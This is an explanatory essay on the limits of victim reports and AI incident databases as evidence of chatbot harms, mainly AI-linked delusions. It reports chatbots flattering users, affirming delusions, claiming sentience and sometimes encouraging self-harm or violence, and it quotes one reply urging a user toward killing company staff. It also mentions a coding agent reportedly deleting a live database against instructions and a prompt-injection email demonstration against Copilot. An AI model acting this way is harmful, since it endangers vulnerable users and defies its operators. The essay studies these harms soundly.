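# Self-selected victim reports and incident databases as evidence of AI harm

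## Who collects reports of AI harm, and what a report contains

People who believe an AI system harmed them or someone close to them often tell a support group, a journalist or a lawyer, or post online, where an editor of a public database may find the story. These accounts are self-selected reports, because someone chose to send or publish them rather than being sampled and asked by a researcher. An incident database is a public list of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Editors or software usually compile it from news stories.

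Self-selected reports of AI harm tend to arrive before any other evidence. During 2025, for example, relatives, reporters and plaintiffs described people who had come to believe, over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT or a similar product, that the software was conscious or that they had made a discovery of world importance. The press called this AI psychosis, which is not a diagnosis. In November 2025, psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco released what seems to be the first medical case study of new psychosis associated with AI. By then one support group had already collected nearly 250 claims of harm, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*. Those claims can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because nobody had counted the people who had similar conversations and came to no harm.

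### A support group and its web form

The Human Line Project began with one family in Quebec. In March 2025, a relative of Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old business coach, wrote to the family that he, the relative, had developed a sentient AI on top of ChatGPT that was capable of love. *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025) recounts what followed. Police found the man, who had apparently gone days without food or sleep, and took him to a psychiatric hospital. Brisson looked for similar cases and sent two questionnaires he had written to people who had posted about such experiences, mostly on Reddit. Ten people answered in the first week, and six of them described a death or a hospital stay.

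Accounts differ on how many people Brisson wrote to. Patriquin gives more than 100, but in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), Brisson remembers messaging "probably 25". Earlier, in July 2025, he had told Harrison Dupré, in *Support Group Launches for People Suffering "AI Psychosis"*, of six suicides or hospitalisations among eight responses. The figure of six is the same in each account, but the number of people contacted varies, so the response rate could be under 10% or about 40%. Even a firm number would not make six in ten a hospitalisation rate for chatbot users, because Brisson had written only to people who were already posting about AI delusions.

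Brisson also put a Google form on the project's website so that people could describe their experience anonymously. According to Patriquin, the questionnaires cover whether the person lost a job or went to hospital, whether they believe the AI is conscious or alive, and how their behaviour has changed since they started talking to it. Friends and relatives can answer too. Someone whose long conversations with a chatbot ended well has no reason to fill in a form. Staff and volunteers also keep searching Reddit and other forums for new stories, so the size of the collection depends partly on how much they search.

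By July 2025 the form had received more than 50 submissions, and about two dozen people were active in the project's group chat. By late November there were 240 to 250 cases, and the chat had close to 200 members. A May 2026 BBC report, reposted by Hiru News, gives 414 cases from 31 countries. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* puts membership at about 400 in 2026, though only about 20 people attend the meetings each week.

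The number of cases is easy to confuse with the number of members, especially now that both are near 400. Members include relatives and a few clinicians and AI researchers, and moderators interview newcomers by video before admitting them. A case only has to be submitted. Patriquin calls the 240 cases "a small sample" of a much larger number of troubled users. That is fair in ordinary English, but the cases are not a statistical sample, because nobody drew them from that larger group.

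### Journalists and lawyers

Reporters gather cases through interviews and open invitations to readers. Harrison Dupré, for example, uses a box in her articles to ask people who have had mental health trouble after using an AI product to write in. For its May 2026 report, the BBC spoke to 14 people in their 20s to 50s, from six countries, who had experienced delusions after using various chatbots.

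Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in Northern Ireland, began talking to Ani, a character in the Grok chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. He says he became hooked after his cat died in August 2025. Two weeks after he first used the app, he was sitting in his kitchen at three in the morning with a knife and a hammer, waiting for a van full of people. The chatbot had told him, by voice, that they were coming to kill him. He went outside with the hammer and found an empty street. Hourican had recorded many of the conversations and gave the recordings to the BBC.

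A neurologist in Japan, whom the BBC calls Taka, gave the BBC only some of his chat logs. He says that while he was on a train, ChatGPT confirmed his suspicion that there was a bomb in his backpack. The logs he shared do not include that exchange; they pick up after he had met the police. A tally of 14 counts Taka and Hourican equally, though a journalist could check much more of Hourican's story than of Taka's.

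Lawyers collect reports of harm in legal complaints, which set out the plaintiff's allegations in terms chosen to win, before the defendant has answered. In November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project, a non-profit in Washington, filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had caused delusions, breakdowns and suicides. One plaintiff, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from Ontario, spent three weeks convinced that he and ChatGPT had found mathematics that could break encryption. He alleges that the episode ruined his reputation, estranged him from his family and set off a mental health crisis. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and point people towards real-world support.

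Brooks's case also shows how much these collections overlap. Brisson found him on Reddit and sent him a questionnaire. Brooks told his story to *The New York Times*, helped found the support group, became the Human Line's first employee, and reached the lawyers through a Human Line referral. Other members found the group after reading or watching reports about him. Some of the BBC's 14 also belong to it. When a newspaper, a lawsuit and a support group all describe the same kind of harm, they may be describing some of the same people, so together they can be much weaker evidence than three independent sources.

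### From news story to database record

Database editors work from what others have already published. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive with detailed rules, set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The rules' central distinction is between a report, which is a source document such as a news article or a court filing, and an incident, which is the event it describes. Each incident gets one numbered record, which can be linked to any number of reports.

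An editor considering the BBC's story about Hourican for the archive must first establish that there was a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, actual harm or a near miss, and at least one adequate source. Most of these are easy, because the event took place on a night in mid-August 2025, the system was Grok, a man armed himself against imaginary attackers, and there are recordings. The causal role is harder. Atherton and McGregor have editors consider whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system, but an editor working from a news story can only judge how plausible the story makes that causal role. They acknowledge that the archive records publicly documented allegations, and that calling a system "implicated" does not mean that anyone has proved a defect or sole responsibility.

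Next the editor searches for an existing record, because a second article about the same event must not become a second incident. Duplicates can be hard to recognize because details change in retelling, as they did in the Hourican story. Futurism changed the two weeks of chatting to "several weeks". The Korean news agency Yonhap also relayed the story, and The Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*, which relayed Yonhap, gives the man's name as Ourican. A search for the correct spelling could miss that version. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to try alternate spellings, and to base the record on the original reporting rather than on rewrites that add nothing.

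The editor then writes the record. Its date is when the harm occurred, here August 2025, and the editor uses a publication date only as a last resort. The record has a short title in the past tense, a neutral description of about 500 characters, and tags for the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the system. The wording depends on the strength of the evidence. The guide's example title about the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell presents AI-generated errors in a bankruptcy motion as fact, but editors use "allegedly" or "reportedly" for a pending lawsuit or an unconfirmed account. If Hourican later sued, or xAI apologised, the editor would add that to the same record.

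The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that uses software for much of this work. Its record of the same case, *AI Chatbot Grok Induces Delusions and Dangerous Behavior in User* (2026), contains a machine-written summary and a machine-written justification for classing the event as an incident, meaning that harm occurred, rather than a hazard, where harm is only possible. The record does not use the word "reportedly". According to the summary, the chatbot "convinced him he was in danger", and the justification treats the AI's causal role as settled. The entry is dated 27 July 2026, about eleven months after the night in question. The OECD says the contents should not be reported as its official view.

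The monitor also includes composite entries, which describe a general problem or a statistic rather than a single event. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) groups news articles about multiple patients and legal complaints into one incident. Under the AIID's rules, a source that reports a pattern without identifiable cases would normally go into a separate class called "issues". One incident in the OECD's total can therefore involve one person or an unknown number of patients.

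Two other collections are in common use. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent repository with a broader scope, since it includes public controversies as well as harmful events. MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify the incidents reported in the AIID and rate their severity in ten categories of harm, but adds no cases of its own. MIT reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and warns that voluntary reporting leaves some sampling bias in the data. Better classification doesn't correct that bias, and because the tracker uses the AIID's reports, it can't independently confirm a trend found there.

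Totals can also change through editing alone. Atherton and McGregor note that a company's counts change when editors merge two names for it, and they advise researchers to record the date they took a figure.

### What a count of reports measures

Reports and incidents need separate counts. The BBC's article is one report covering 14 people's episodes, while Hourican's single episode has several reports. Neither count is a rate. A rate divides the number of harms by the exposure, which is the number of people, conversations or miles that could have involved the harm. Two common measures for illnesses are incidence and prevalence. Incidence is the number of new cases in a group over a period: if 3 of 1,000 users develop delusions during a year, the incidence is 3 per 1,000 per year. Prevalence is the share of a group who have the condition at a given time, so if one of those 1,000 is delusional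 on 1 June, the prevalence that day is 0.1%. A short illness can have a high incidence and a low prevalence, so one survey's incidence is not comparable with another's prevalence.

What a collector holds is a count of reports, and that count is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability

The reporting probability is the chance that a harm ends up in the collection. "Harm" here means that the bad outcome happened to someone who was using the system, whatever the cause. The identity also assumes one report per harm and no false reports, so duplicates and mistaken claims add to the number of reports it gives.

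Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Imagine two chatbots, each with 10 million users in a year.

| | Share of users harmed | People harmed | Reporting probability | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare harm, often reported | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Common harm, seldom reported | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.4% | 40 |

The collector has 40 reports either way, although the second product harmed a hundred times as many people. Reading the reports more closely would not help the collector tell which situation is real, because the two differ only in how many harmed people did not report. The Human Line's 414 cases have the same problem. Companies publish rough user numbers, so exposure is partly known, but the harm per user and the probability that a harmed person reports are both unknown, and researchers cannot work out either from the number of reports and users alone. For this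 reason, Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure and an account of coverage bias.

People use these reports to answer four questions, and the reports are better evidence for some than for others. The easiest to answer is whether a harm exists at all. One sound case can be enough to show that it does, and a case will turn up eventually as long as there is some chance that cases get reported. An empty database does not show that a harm is absent, because the harm may occur without anyone reporting it.

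Estimating how common the harm is requires all of the missing numbers, but determining whether it is becoming more common requires somewhat less. If the probability that a case is reported has stayed the same, we don't need to know that probability, and reports growing faster than exposure would show that the harm is becoming more common. A constant reporting probability is a strong assumption for a group whose volunteers search for cases and whose founder appears in the news.

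The identity has no term for whether the AI caused the harm. Some people would become delusional each year even if chatbots didn't exist, and some of them will have been using one at the time. Determining whether the AI was the cause requires a comparison with the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs anyway, and a collection made up only of people who came to harm does not include that rate.

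## What a single report can establish

A report can be nearly conclusive for one claim about chatbots and almost worthless for another, even if every word of it is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, explains why. Its odds form is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a claim with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 4. A reader holds the prior odds before seeing the evidence and should hold the posterior odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. For a claim H and evidence E:

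P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

A likelihood ratio of 20 turns odds of 1 to 4 into 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however moving the story. Readers naturally ask how well a story fits the claim, which is the numerator of the ratio, but less often ask how likely they were to hear the same story if the claim were false, which is the denominator.

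### Affirming delusions and causing psychosis

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) quotes a conversation in which a man who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first. It said that if he still wanted to burn them after that, he should "do it with her beside you".

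One genuine transcript of a chatbot affirming a user's delusion shows that chatbots sometimes do this, so a doubter has to argue that someone forged, altered or misread it. Suppose a reader initially gives the claim that chatbots sometimes affirm delusions a probability of 0.1. If the claim is true, the probability that a transcript like this surfaces might be 0.9. If it is false, the probability that a fake or misread transcript surfaces and survives checking might be 0.001. The likelihood ratio is then 900, and the odds go from 9 to 1 against the claim to 100 to 1 in its favour. The ratio depends heavily on how well the transcript was checked. For a screenshot that anyone could have edited, the 0.001 might be 0.3, and the ratio would fall to 3.

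The claim that chatbots raise the rate of psychosis is much harder to support with a single report of someone becoming psychotic while using one. Suppose 1,000 chatbot users would have become psychotic anyway, and each case has a 1% chance of reaching a collector, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then 1 − 0.99^1,000, or about 99.996%, even if chatbots have no effect. If chatbots doubled the number of cases to 2,000, that chance would be only slightly higher. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.00004, and a reader who thought the claim 50% likely before the report should think it about 50.001% likely afterwards.

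The result depends on how easily cases come to light:

| Chance that a case reaches a collector | At least one report if chatbots have no effect (1,000 cases) | At least one report if chatbots double the cases (2,000) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% | almost 100% | 1.00004 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63.2% | 86.5% | 1.37 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.99 |

The existence of at least one report is weak evidence that chatbots double the rate of delusions, even where reports are rare. The likelihood ratio for a doubling over no effect is 1 plus the probability of getting no reports if chatbots have no effect, so it can't exceed 2. Details of the affected person's history, such as whether the delusion faded once they stopped chatting, can raise the ratio.

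John Earman and Wesley Salmon, in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* (1992), separate two meanings of "confirm" that people easily confuse here. Evidence confirms a hypothesis incrementally if it raises the hypothesis's probability at all, and absolutely if it makes the hypothesis highly probable. A report of psychosis during chatbot use confirms a harmful effect incrementally, even at a ratio of 1.00004, but it would have to confirm the effect absolutely to serve as proof.

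### Why the route matters

The strength of a single report as evidence depends on how the case reached the researcher. Suppose a researcher picks one chatbot user at random and finds that this person became psychotic during the year. That outcome is twice as probable if chatbots have doubled the rate of psychosis, so the likelihood ratio is 2. If the same person, with the same illness and transcript, had instead answered a public appeal, the ratio would be roughly 1. SPIRALS, a Stanford research project on the psychological risks of chatbots, makes such an appeal on its home page: "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" With enough coincidental cases, someone would answer whether or not chatbots cause psychosis.

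The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave a general rule in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the requirement of total evidence, which says that anyone who applies inductive logic to a real situation must use all the relevant evidence available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he regarded this as part of the methodology of induction. A separate rule is needed because the logic itself gives a probability for any evidence, even if it is incomplete and misleading. If a report that a user became psychotic came from an appeal for such users, the appeal is part of the relevant evidence too.

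In *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), the physicist Arthur Eddington imagines a scientist who studies sea life by casting a net and concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long. An onlooker objects that many smaller creatures slip through the mesh. The scientist replies that whatever his net can't catch is outside his subject. A second onlooker points out that he could have reached the same conclusion more easily by examining the net.

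Eddington thought that some supposed laws of physics reflect the observer's equipment. Findings from a collection of harm reports can similarly reflect its entry conditions. Before drawing a conclusion, readers can check those conditions and ask which findings anyone could have predicted from them alone.

### What makes testimony stronger

Someone who describes a breakdown to a support group is remembering a period when, by their own account, they could not tell what was real. They may also have read about AI psychosis since then and reinterpreted the episode in those terms. Messages and recordings from the time are not affected by that hindsight, so Adam Hourican's recordings of Grok are stronger evidence than the Japan-based neurologist's memory of the exchange about the bomb.

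A full log is better than an excerpt, because messages the reader can't see may have shaped the ones on the page. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving AI models stretches of real conversations, usually about 20 messages long, and scoring the replies. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time when 350 earlier messages were added. The missing messages can also change what an exchange means. One user in the study that quotes the AI girlfriend conversation began by having the chatbot write fiction and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character, yet pages from early and late in that log might look much the same.

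Even a full export can misrepresent a conversation. ChatGPT stores each conversation as a branching tree, with a new branch whenever the user regenerates a reply or edits a message, and Moore and colleagues had to keep only one branch of each tree. If a user regenerated a reply five times until the chatbot agreed with them, the resulting transcript could make it look as if the chatbot had agreed at once. The researchers also left out any hidden messages in the export, which can influence the replies but never appear on the user's screen.

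Witnesses are useful for what they saw themselves. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users' posts, includes a post about a friend who developed spiritual delusions after talking to ChatGPT for a long time. The person posting can vouch for how the friend behaved, but probably not for what the chatbot wrote. A hospital record would establish the date of an admission, but little about the chats. The best-supported cases combine sources like these, so that each covers something the others can't.

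Agreement between accounts is strong evidence when the people have had no contact. If three strangers each give a report with a likelihood ratio of 5, the ratios multiply to 125. If two of them took the story from the third, the total stays close to 5. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people from an online community for those who had been through such episodes, and repeatedly heard much the same story. People had started with a practical task and drifted into emotional support, role-play or grand theories, with strong validation from the chatbot, and several came to believe that it was alive. But members of an online community read one another's stories, and the cases in the press overlap with those in the support groups, so nine similar accounts from one place are weaker evidence than nine from strangers.

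Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, avoided this problem by giving ChatGPT test conversations and having people read the replies, instead of relying on victims. One reader noted that GPT-4o, the model many of the reported victims had used, "claimed consciousness" at one point. Another thought that the newer GPT-5 understood its position as a machine very well, though in other conversations readers still saw it play along with a delusion. Whoever wrote the test conversations may have had the press cases in mind, but the replies came directly from the software and don't depend on anyone's memory.

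### Believing the person

Demands for logs and witnesses can become an excuse for not listening. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. One of her examples is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose truthful evidence a white jury will not believe. Another is Marge Sherwood in the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, who correctly suspects Ripley of murder. The victim's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. Fricker holds that testimonial injustice wrongs the speaker as a knower and also deprives the hearer of knowledge.

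Prejudice makes it easy to dismiss people who have been psychotic or who admit to having fallen in love with a chatbot. A prejudiced hearer overestimates how often such people make things up, and so assigns their reports too low a likelihood ratio. This is a serious problem when a harm is new, because the first people to report it may be the only source of evidence for months.

Fricker also describes hermeneutical injustice, where people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society has no concept for it. Her main example is sexual harassment before the term existed. Moore and colleagues similarly suggest that a vocabulary for psychological harm from chatbots could help more people come forward.

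All of this is a good reason to believe people about what happened to them, but it doesn't establish what caused it. Even if every report is honest and accurate, the calculation with 1,000 coincidental cases gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.00004. A woman may know that she stopped sleeping, that the chatbot called her a genius and that she was in hospital a month later. But neither she nor her psychiatrist can observe whether she would have fallen ill that year without the chatbot. Her opinion about the cause still deserves a hearing, since she knows what she was like before. An interviewer can also ask her about earlier episodes, drugs or sleep without treating her unjustly, provided that the interviewer would ask anyone the same questions.

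### The logs of 19 users

Moore and colleagues, a team led from Stanford University, obtained the conversations themselves, which most collectors of reports never see in full. From September 2025 to January 2026 they ran a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and respondents could upload their chat logs. The team advertised on a private social media site, through public announcements and by word of mouth. The Human Line Project supplied more logs with the users' consent. Journalists referred some people after investigating the real-life events in their logs, and their reporting confirmed those events.

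The final sample was 19 people, one of whom had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The team excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to parse, or did not appear to show delusions. The paper mentions eight excluded logs but does not make clear how many of them lacked delusions.

The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. This is less evidence than it sounds because one person supplied 31% of the messages, two people supplied 48%, and five of the logs contain only one conversation each. The team had no message times for the eight logs that arrived as PDF or Word files. Only four people gave their age and sex.

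The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up a list of behaviours, or codes, which they cut from 53 to 28. Some codes apply to the user, such as expressing suicidal thoughts. Others apply to the chatbot, such as claiming to be sentient or telling users that their ideas have historic importance. There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers used a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score each message from 0 to 10 on each code, with the three preceding messages as context. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for those that concern harm and a few others.

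The researchers then checked 560 messages without seeing the model's labels. For each code, they took ten messages the model had flagged and ten at random, and three people judged each message. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the human judges scored 0.613 with one another, and the model scored 0.566 against their majority verdict. These scores are respectable for such a subjective task, but most of the model's errors were false positives. The model flagged 96% of the messages the humans accepted (recall), but the humans accepted only 61% of the messages it flagged (precision). Among the random messages, precision was 39%. The model flagged 49 of those and the human majority 25, so many of the study's percentages are probably too high, some perhaps by a factor of two or more.

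Human agreement with the model varied widely between codes. When the model flagged a chatbot message as a claim to sentience, the humans agreed in 13 of 14 cases. When it flagged a message as attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, they agreed in 4 of 13. The finding that chatbots claimed sentience in 21.2% of their messages is therefore much more reliable than the finding that they attributed grand significance in 37.5%.

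The model classified more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, meaning that they flattered or agreed with the user (the figure in the paper's introduction is more than 80%). Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages at the same relative point.

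Two authors read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. It discouraged violence after 16.7% of violent messages. The paper is inconsistent about how often the chatbot encouraged violence: the main text gives 17%, but the introduction and Moore and colleagues' online summary give a third. Only two of the 19 users sent five or more violent messages, so neither percentage is more than weak evidence of how chatbots respond to other people.

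### Which findings survive the selection

A reader could have predicted from the methods section that delusions would appear in all 19 of this study's logs, because the team removed logs without them. The same is at least partly true of the finding that every user took the chatbot to be sentient, since the team counted that belief as one sign of delusion.

The team did not select for sycophancy, so the high rate of it is a real observation about these conversations. But the study can't tie sycophancy to the delusions, because the team didn't code the logs of people who used ChatGPT just as heavily and stayed well. The chatbot may have flattered them just as often. Moore and colleagues warn that several of their codes also fit ordinary conversations.

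Chatbots have affirmed delusions, claimed to be conscious and encouraged violence in real conversations. The way the logs were chosen does not weaken these claims, because selection cannot change what a log contains. The lead author, Jared Moore, stayed close to these claims in an interview for Harrison Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026), saying that chatbots seem to "encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

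Comparisons between messages within the logs are also fairly reliable as descriptions of these 19 people, because the team selected whole logs and not particular sequences of messages. The causes of any differences are less clear. Romantic messages may prolong a conversation, or users who already intend to talk for a long time may be more affectionate from the start.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore et al., 2026) used the same users' logs to study how users and the chatbot influenced each other. It predicted whether each message would endorse a delusion, based on earlier delusional messages from both sides, and let the influence of each message fade over time. The predictions were much better when the chatbot could influence the user than when only the user could influence the chatbot. Users had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than it had on them, but their effect halved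 after 0.46 turns, compared with 0.81 turns for the chatbot's effect on them. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest accumulated effect, so it tended to keep endorsing delusions once it had started. That effect had a half-life of 2.5 turns.

As Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, a cause must come before its effect, but coming first doesn't prove causation. A developing manic episode could by itself make a user's messages more delusional while the chatbot echoed them. The logs also come only from people whose conversations did spiral. Someone who received the same flattery and laughed it off would not have sent in a log, so the chatbot's influence on users in general may well be weaker.

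*DelusionEval* gives some idea of how much selection can inflate a figure. Moore, Mock and colleagues took stretches from 18 users' logs in which the chatbot had shown one of the harmful behaviours, and had various models answer the same user messages again. By the study's codes, 86.2% of the original chatbot replies were delusional. When GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, answered again, the figure was 50.3%. Some fall was to be expected, because the conversations were chosen for their worst replies and a new reply will usually be milder. The replay also lacked the original product's memory and hidden instructions, which may account for some of the gap, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Still, about half of GPT-4o's new replies were delusional, even though nobody had picked them for being harmful. For GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, 15.6% of the new replies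 were delusional.

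## Which harms get reported and which do not

Some kinds of harm are so much more likely to be reported than others that even a large, carefully edited incident database can give a distorted picture of which harms are common. Adam Hourican's night with the hammer had a good chance of reaching such a database, but the case of someone who drifted away from friends over the same weeks because a chatbot was easier company would have almost no chance.

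### From a harm to a database entry

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters a harm must pass through to enter a database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and keep a record of it. The record has to reach someone who reports it, a database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fall within the database's scope.

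Many harms go unreported because no single victim can detect them. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) discusses an Amazon recruiting tool that ranked female applicants lower. A woman marked down by such a tool would learn only that she didn't get an interview. To detect the discrimination, someone would have to compare many applicants, which she can't do.

People who notice a harm can fail to attribute it to AI when they have a more familiar explanation. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of 962 incidents in the AIID, mentions hospital software for predicting sepsis that made significantly more errors than its developer had advertised. If the software fails to raise an alarm, the patient's late diagnosis looks like any other. A psychiatrist can similarly miss a chatbot's part in a delusion. According to the literature review *The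 Parallel Consultation* (2026), some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it.

Harms are hard to record when they happen in private and the evidence is easy to delete. In 2023, girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that AI-generated fake nude images of them had circulated at the school. Some students and staff reportedly saw the images in group chats, but the police never recovered any. The case still reached the AIID because parents organised, the school and the local council responded, and newspapers followed the story. If the parents had not spoken out, the database would probably have had nothing to cite.

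Even a well-documented harm can go unreported if whoever holds the record doesn't share it. Companies have the fullest records of what their chatbots wrote, and Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* that a company's denial blocks or delays information that regulators, courts and the public need. The AIID's editors began tagging companies' public responses to incidents in 2023, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the tagged items did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Most came from other people, such as victims and legislators, or were remarks that a journalist or regulator had extracted. A breakdown also goes unreported when the user tells nobody for fear of ridicule.

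Which incidents get recorded depends on a small number of people. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to the AIID, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932. Most contributors send in stories they happen to read. Richards and colleagues found that the sources are almost all in English, so the database would probably miss an event that only a local paper in Brazil covered. Collection effort also varies over time. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) attribute a drop in AIID reports in 2022 to limits in data collection rather than a real fall in incidents.

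A case that gets this far can still fall outside the database's scope. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry of failures involving AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. The registry leaves out older kinds of software that rank people or decide who is eligible for something. If such a system wrongly refused someone a loan, that person could win in court and make the news, and the case still wouldn't appear. Kumar and colleagues say their registry therefore can't support claims about automated discrimination in general.

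The probability that a harm is reported is the product of its chances of passing each filter, given that it has passed the earlier ones. Suppose a sudden, public harm has a 90% chance at each of the six filters. Then 0.9^6, or about 53%, of such harms reach the database. If a slow, private harm has a 30% chance at each filter, only 0.3^6, or about 0.07%, do. A threefold disadvantage at each filter becomes a 729-fold disadvantage overall. These percentages are invented, but the disadvantages do compound, because the features that make a slow harm hard to notice also make it hard to attribute and to write a news story about.

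### What the databases over-represent

Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to over-represent harms that are sudden, dramatic, new and obviously connected to AI, especially if the victim speaks English, has resources and is willing to talk. They expect databases to under-represent slow, subtle and diffuse harms, as well as harms to marginalised people and people in remote places. Their example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No single borrower can afford to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

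Audits of the databases mostly fit this description. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 public incidents involving people under 18 and coded each by the main harm to the child. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use and 36 for emotional distress. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that sexualised images outweigh emotional dependency, because dependency develops in private and seldom produces an event that anyone can report. Every account came from a third party, such as a journalist, a litigant or a platform, rather than from a child.

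The audit also depends heavily on one source. The OECD's monitor provided 1,143 of the 1,331 incidents, the repository AIAAIC 141 and the AIID 47, so any quirk in how the OECD's software selects news carries over into the results.

Ledford had trouble finding harms to workers in the AIID, which in August 2024 held 721 incidents and had no direct way to filter for workers. Ledford therefore searched the news reports for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the results, and identified 57 incidents about labour. A search for "scheduling" returned six incidents, all of them relevant, but missed most of the others. A search for "compensation" returned 33, of which only 11 were relevant. A policymaker who runs one obvious search could easily conclude that AI seldom harms workers.

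The OECD's monitor does have a label for workers, and Ledford found 600 US incidents under it between January 2023 and August 2024, concentrated in arts, entertainment and recreation. Hollywood had been on strike, partly over AI, and newspapers covered the strikes heavily. Ledford points out that the amount of coverage an industry gets need not match how exposed its workers are. The label is also broad, covering both people whose jobs AI changes and engineers under pressure to build AI.

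For AI agents, the bias comes largely from security researchers, who look for flaws and publish what they find. Kumar and colleagues separate demonstrations of what could go wrong from cases where somebody was actually harmed. One case of actual harm occurred in July 2025, when a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. An email that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data is only a demonstration, because no customer is known to have lost anything.

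The registry has 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of them (24%) involve real harm. The registry's largest source, an independent research site called Embrace the Red, contributed 75 of the 336 records, none of which involve real harm. Without that site, the share is 31% (81 of 261), and without the ten largest sources it is 40%. Kumar and colleagues don't offer any of these figures as the true share. The result depends on how much a few websites publish, and people seldom write up safeguards that work.

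Selection of this kind can also make two things appear related. In the same 336 records, real harm occurred in 8% of those involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. Autonomy may make agents more harmful, but the gap could come entirely from who wrote about each type of system. Research demonstrations and flaws that researchers disclosed to vendors almost never involve real harm, and they make up 76 of the 83 assistant records but only 26 of the 59 records for fully autonomous systems.

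### How a support group finds its members

Support groups find some cases without newspapers, but their own selection favours people who resemble existing members. Harrison Dupré describes a developer who had watched a close friend's family fall apart after a spouse developed AI-driven delusions. He searched the web for words that seemed associated with those delusions and found hundreds of pages by people apparently in similar trouble. Members of the Human Line Project's group have since been struck by how many cases share words such as "recursion", "glyph" and "spiral".

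The shared vocabulary may well reflect something about how chatbots write, but a search for those words would produce the same overlap even if most people with chatbot-related delusions never used them. The search would miss, for example, a man whose chatbot encourages his belief that his neighbours are poisoning him.

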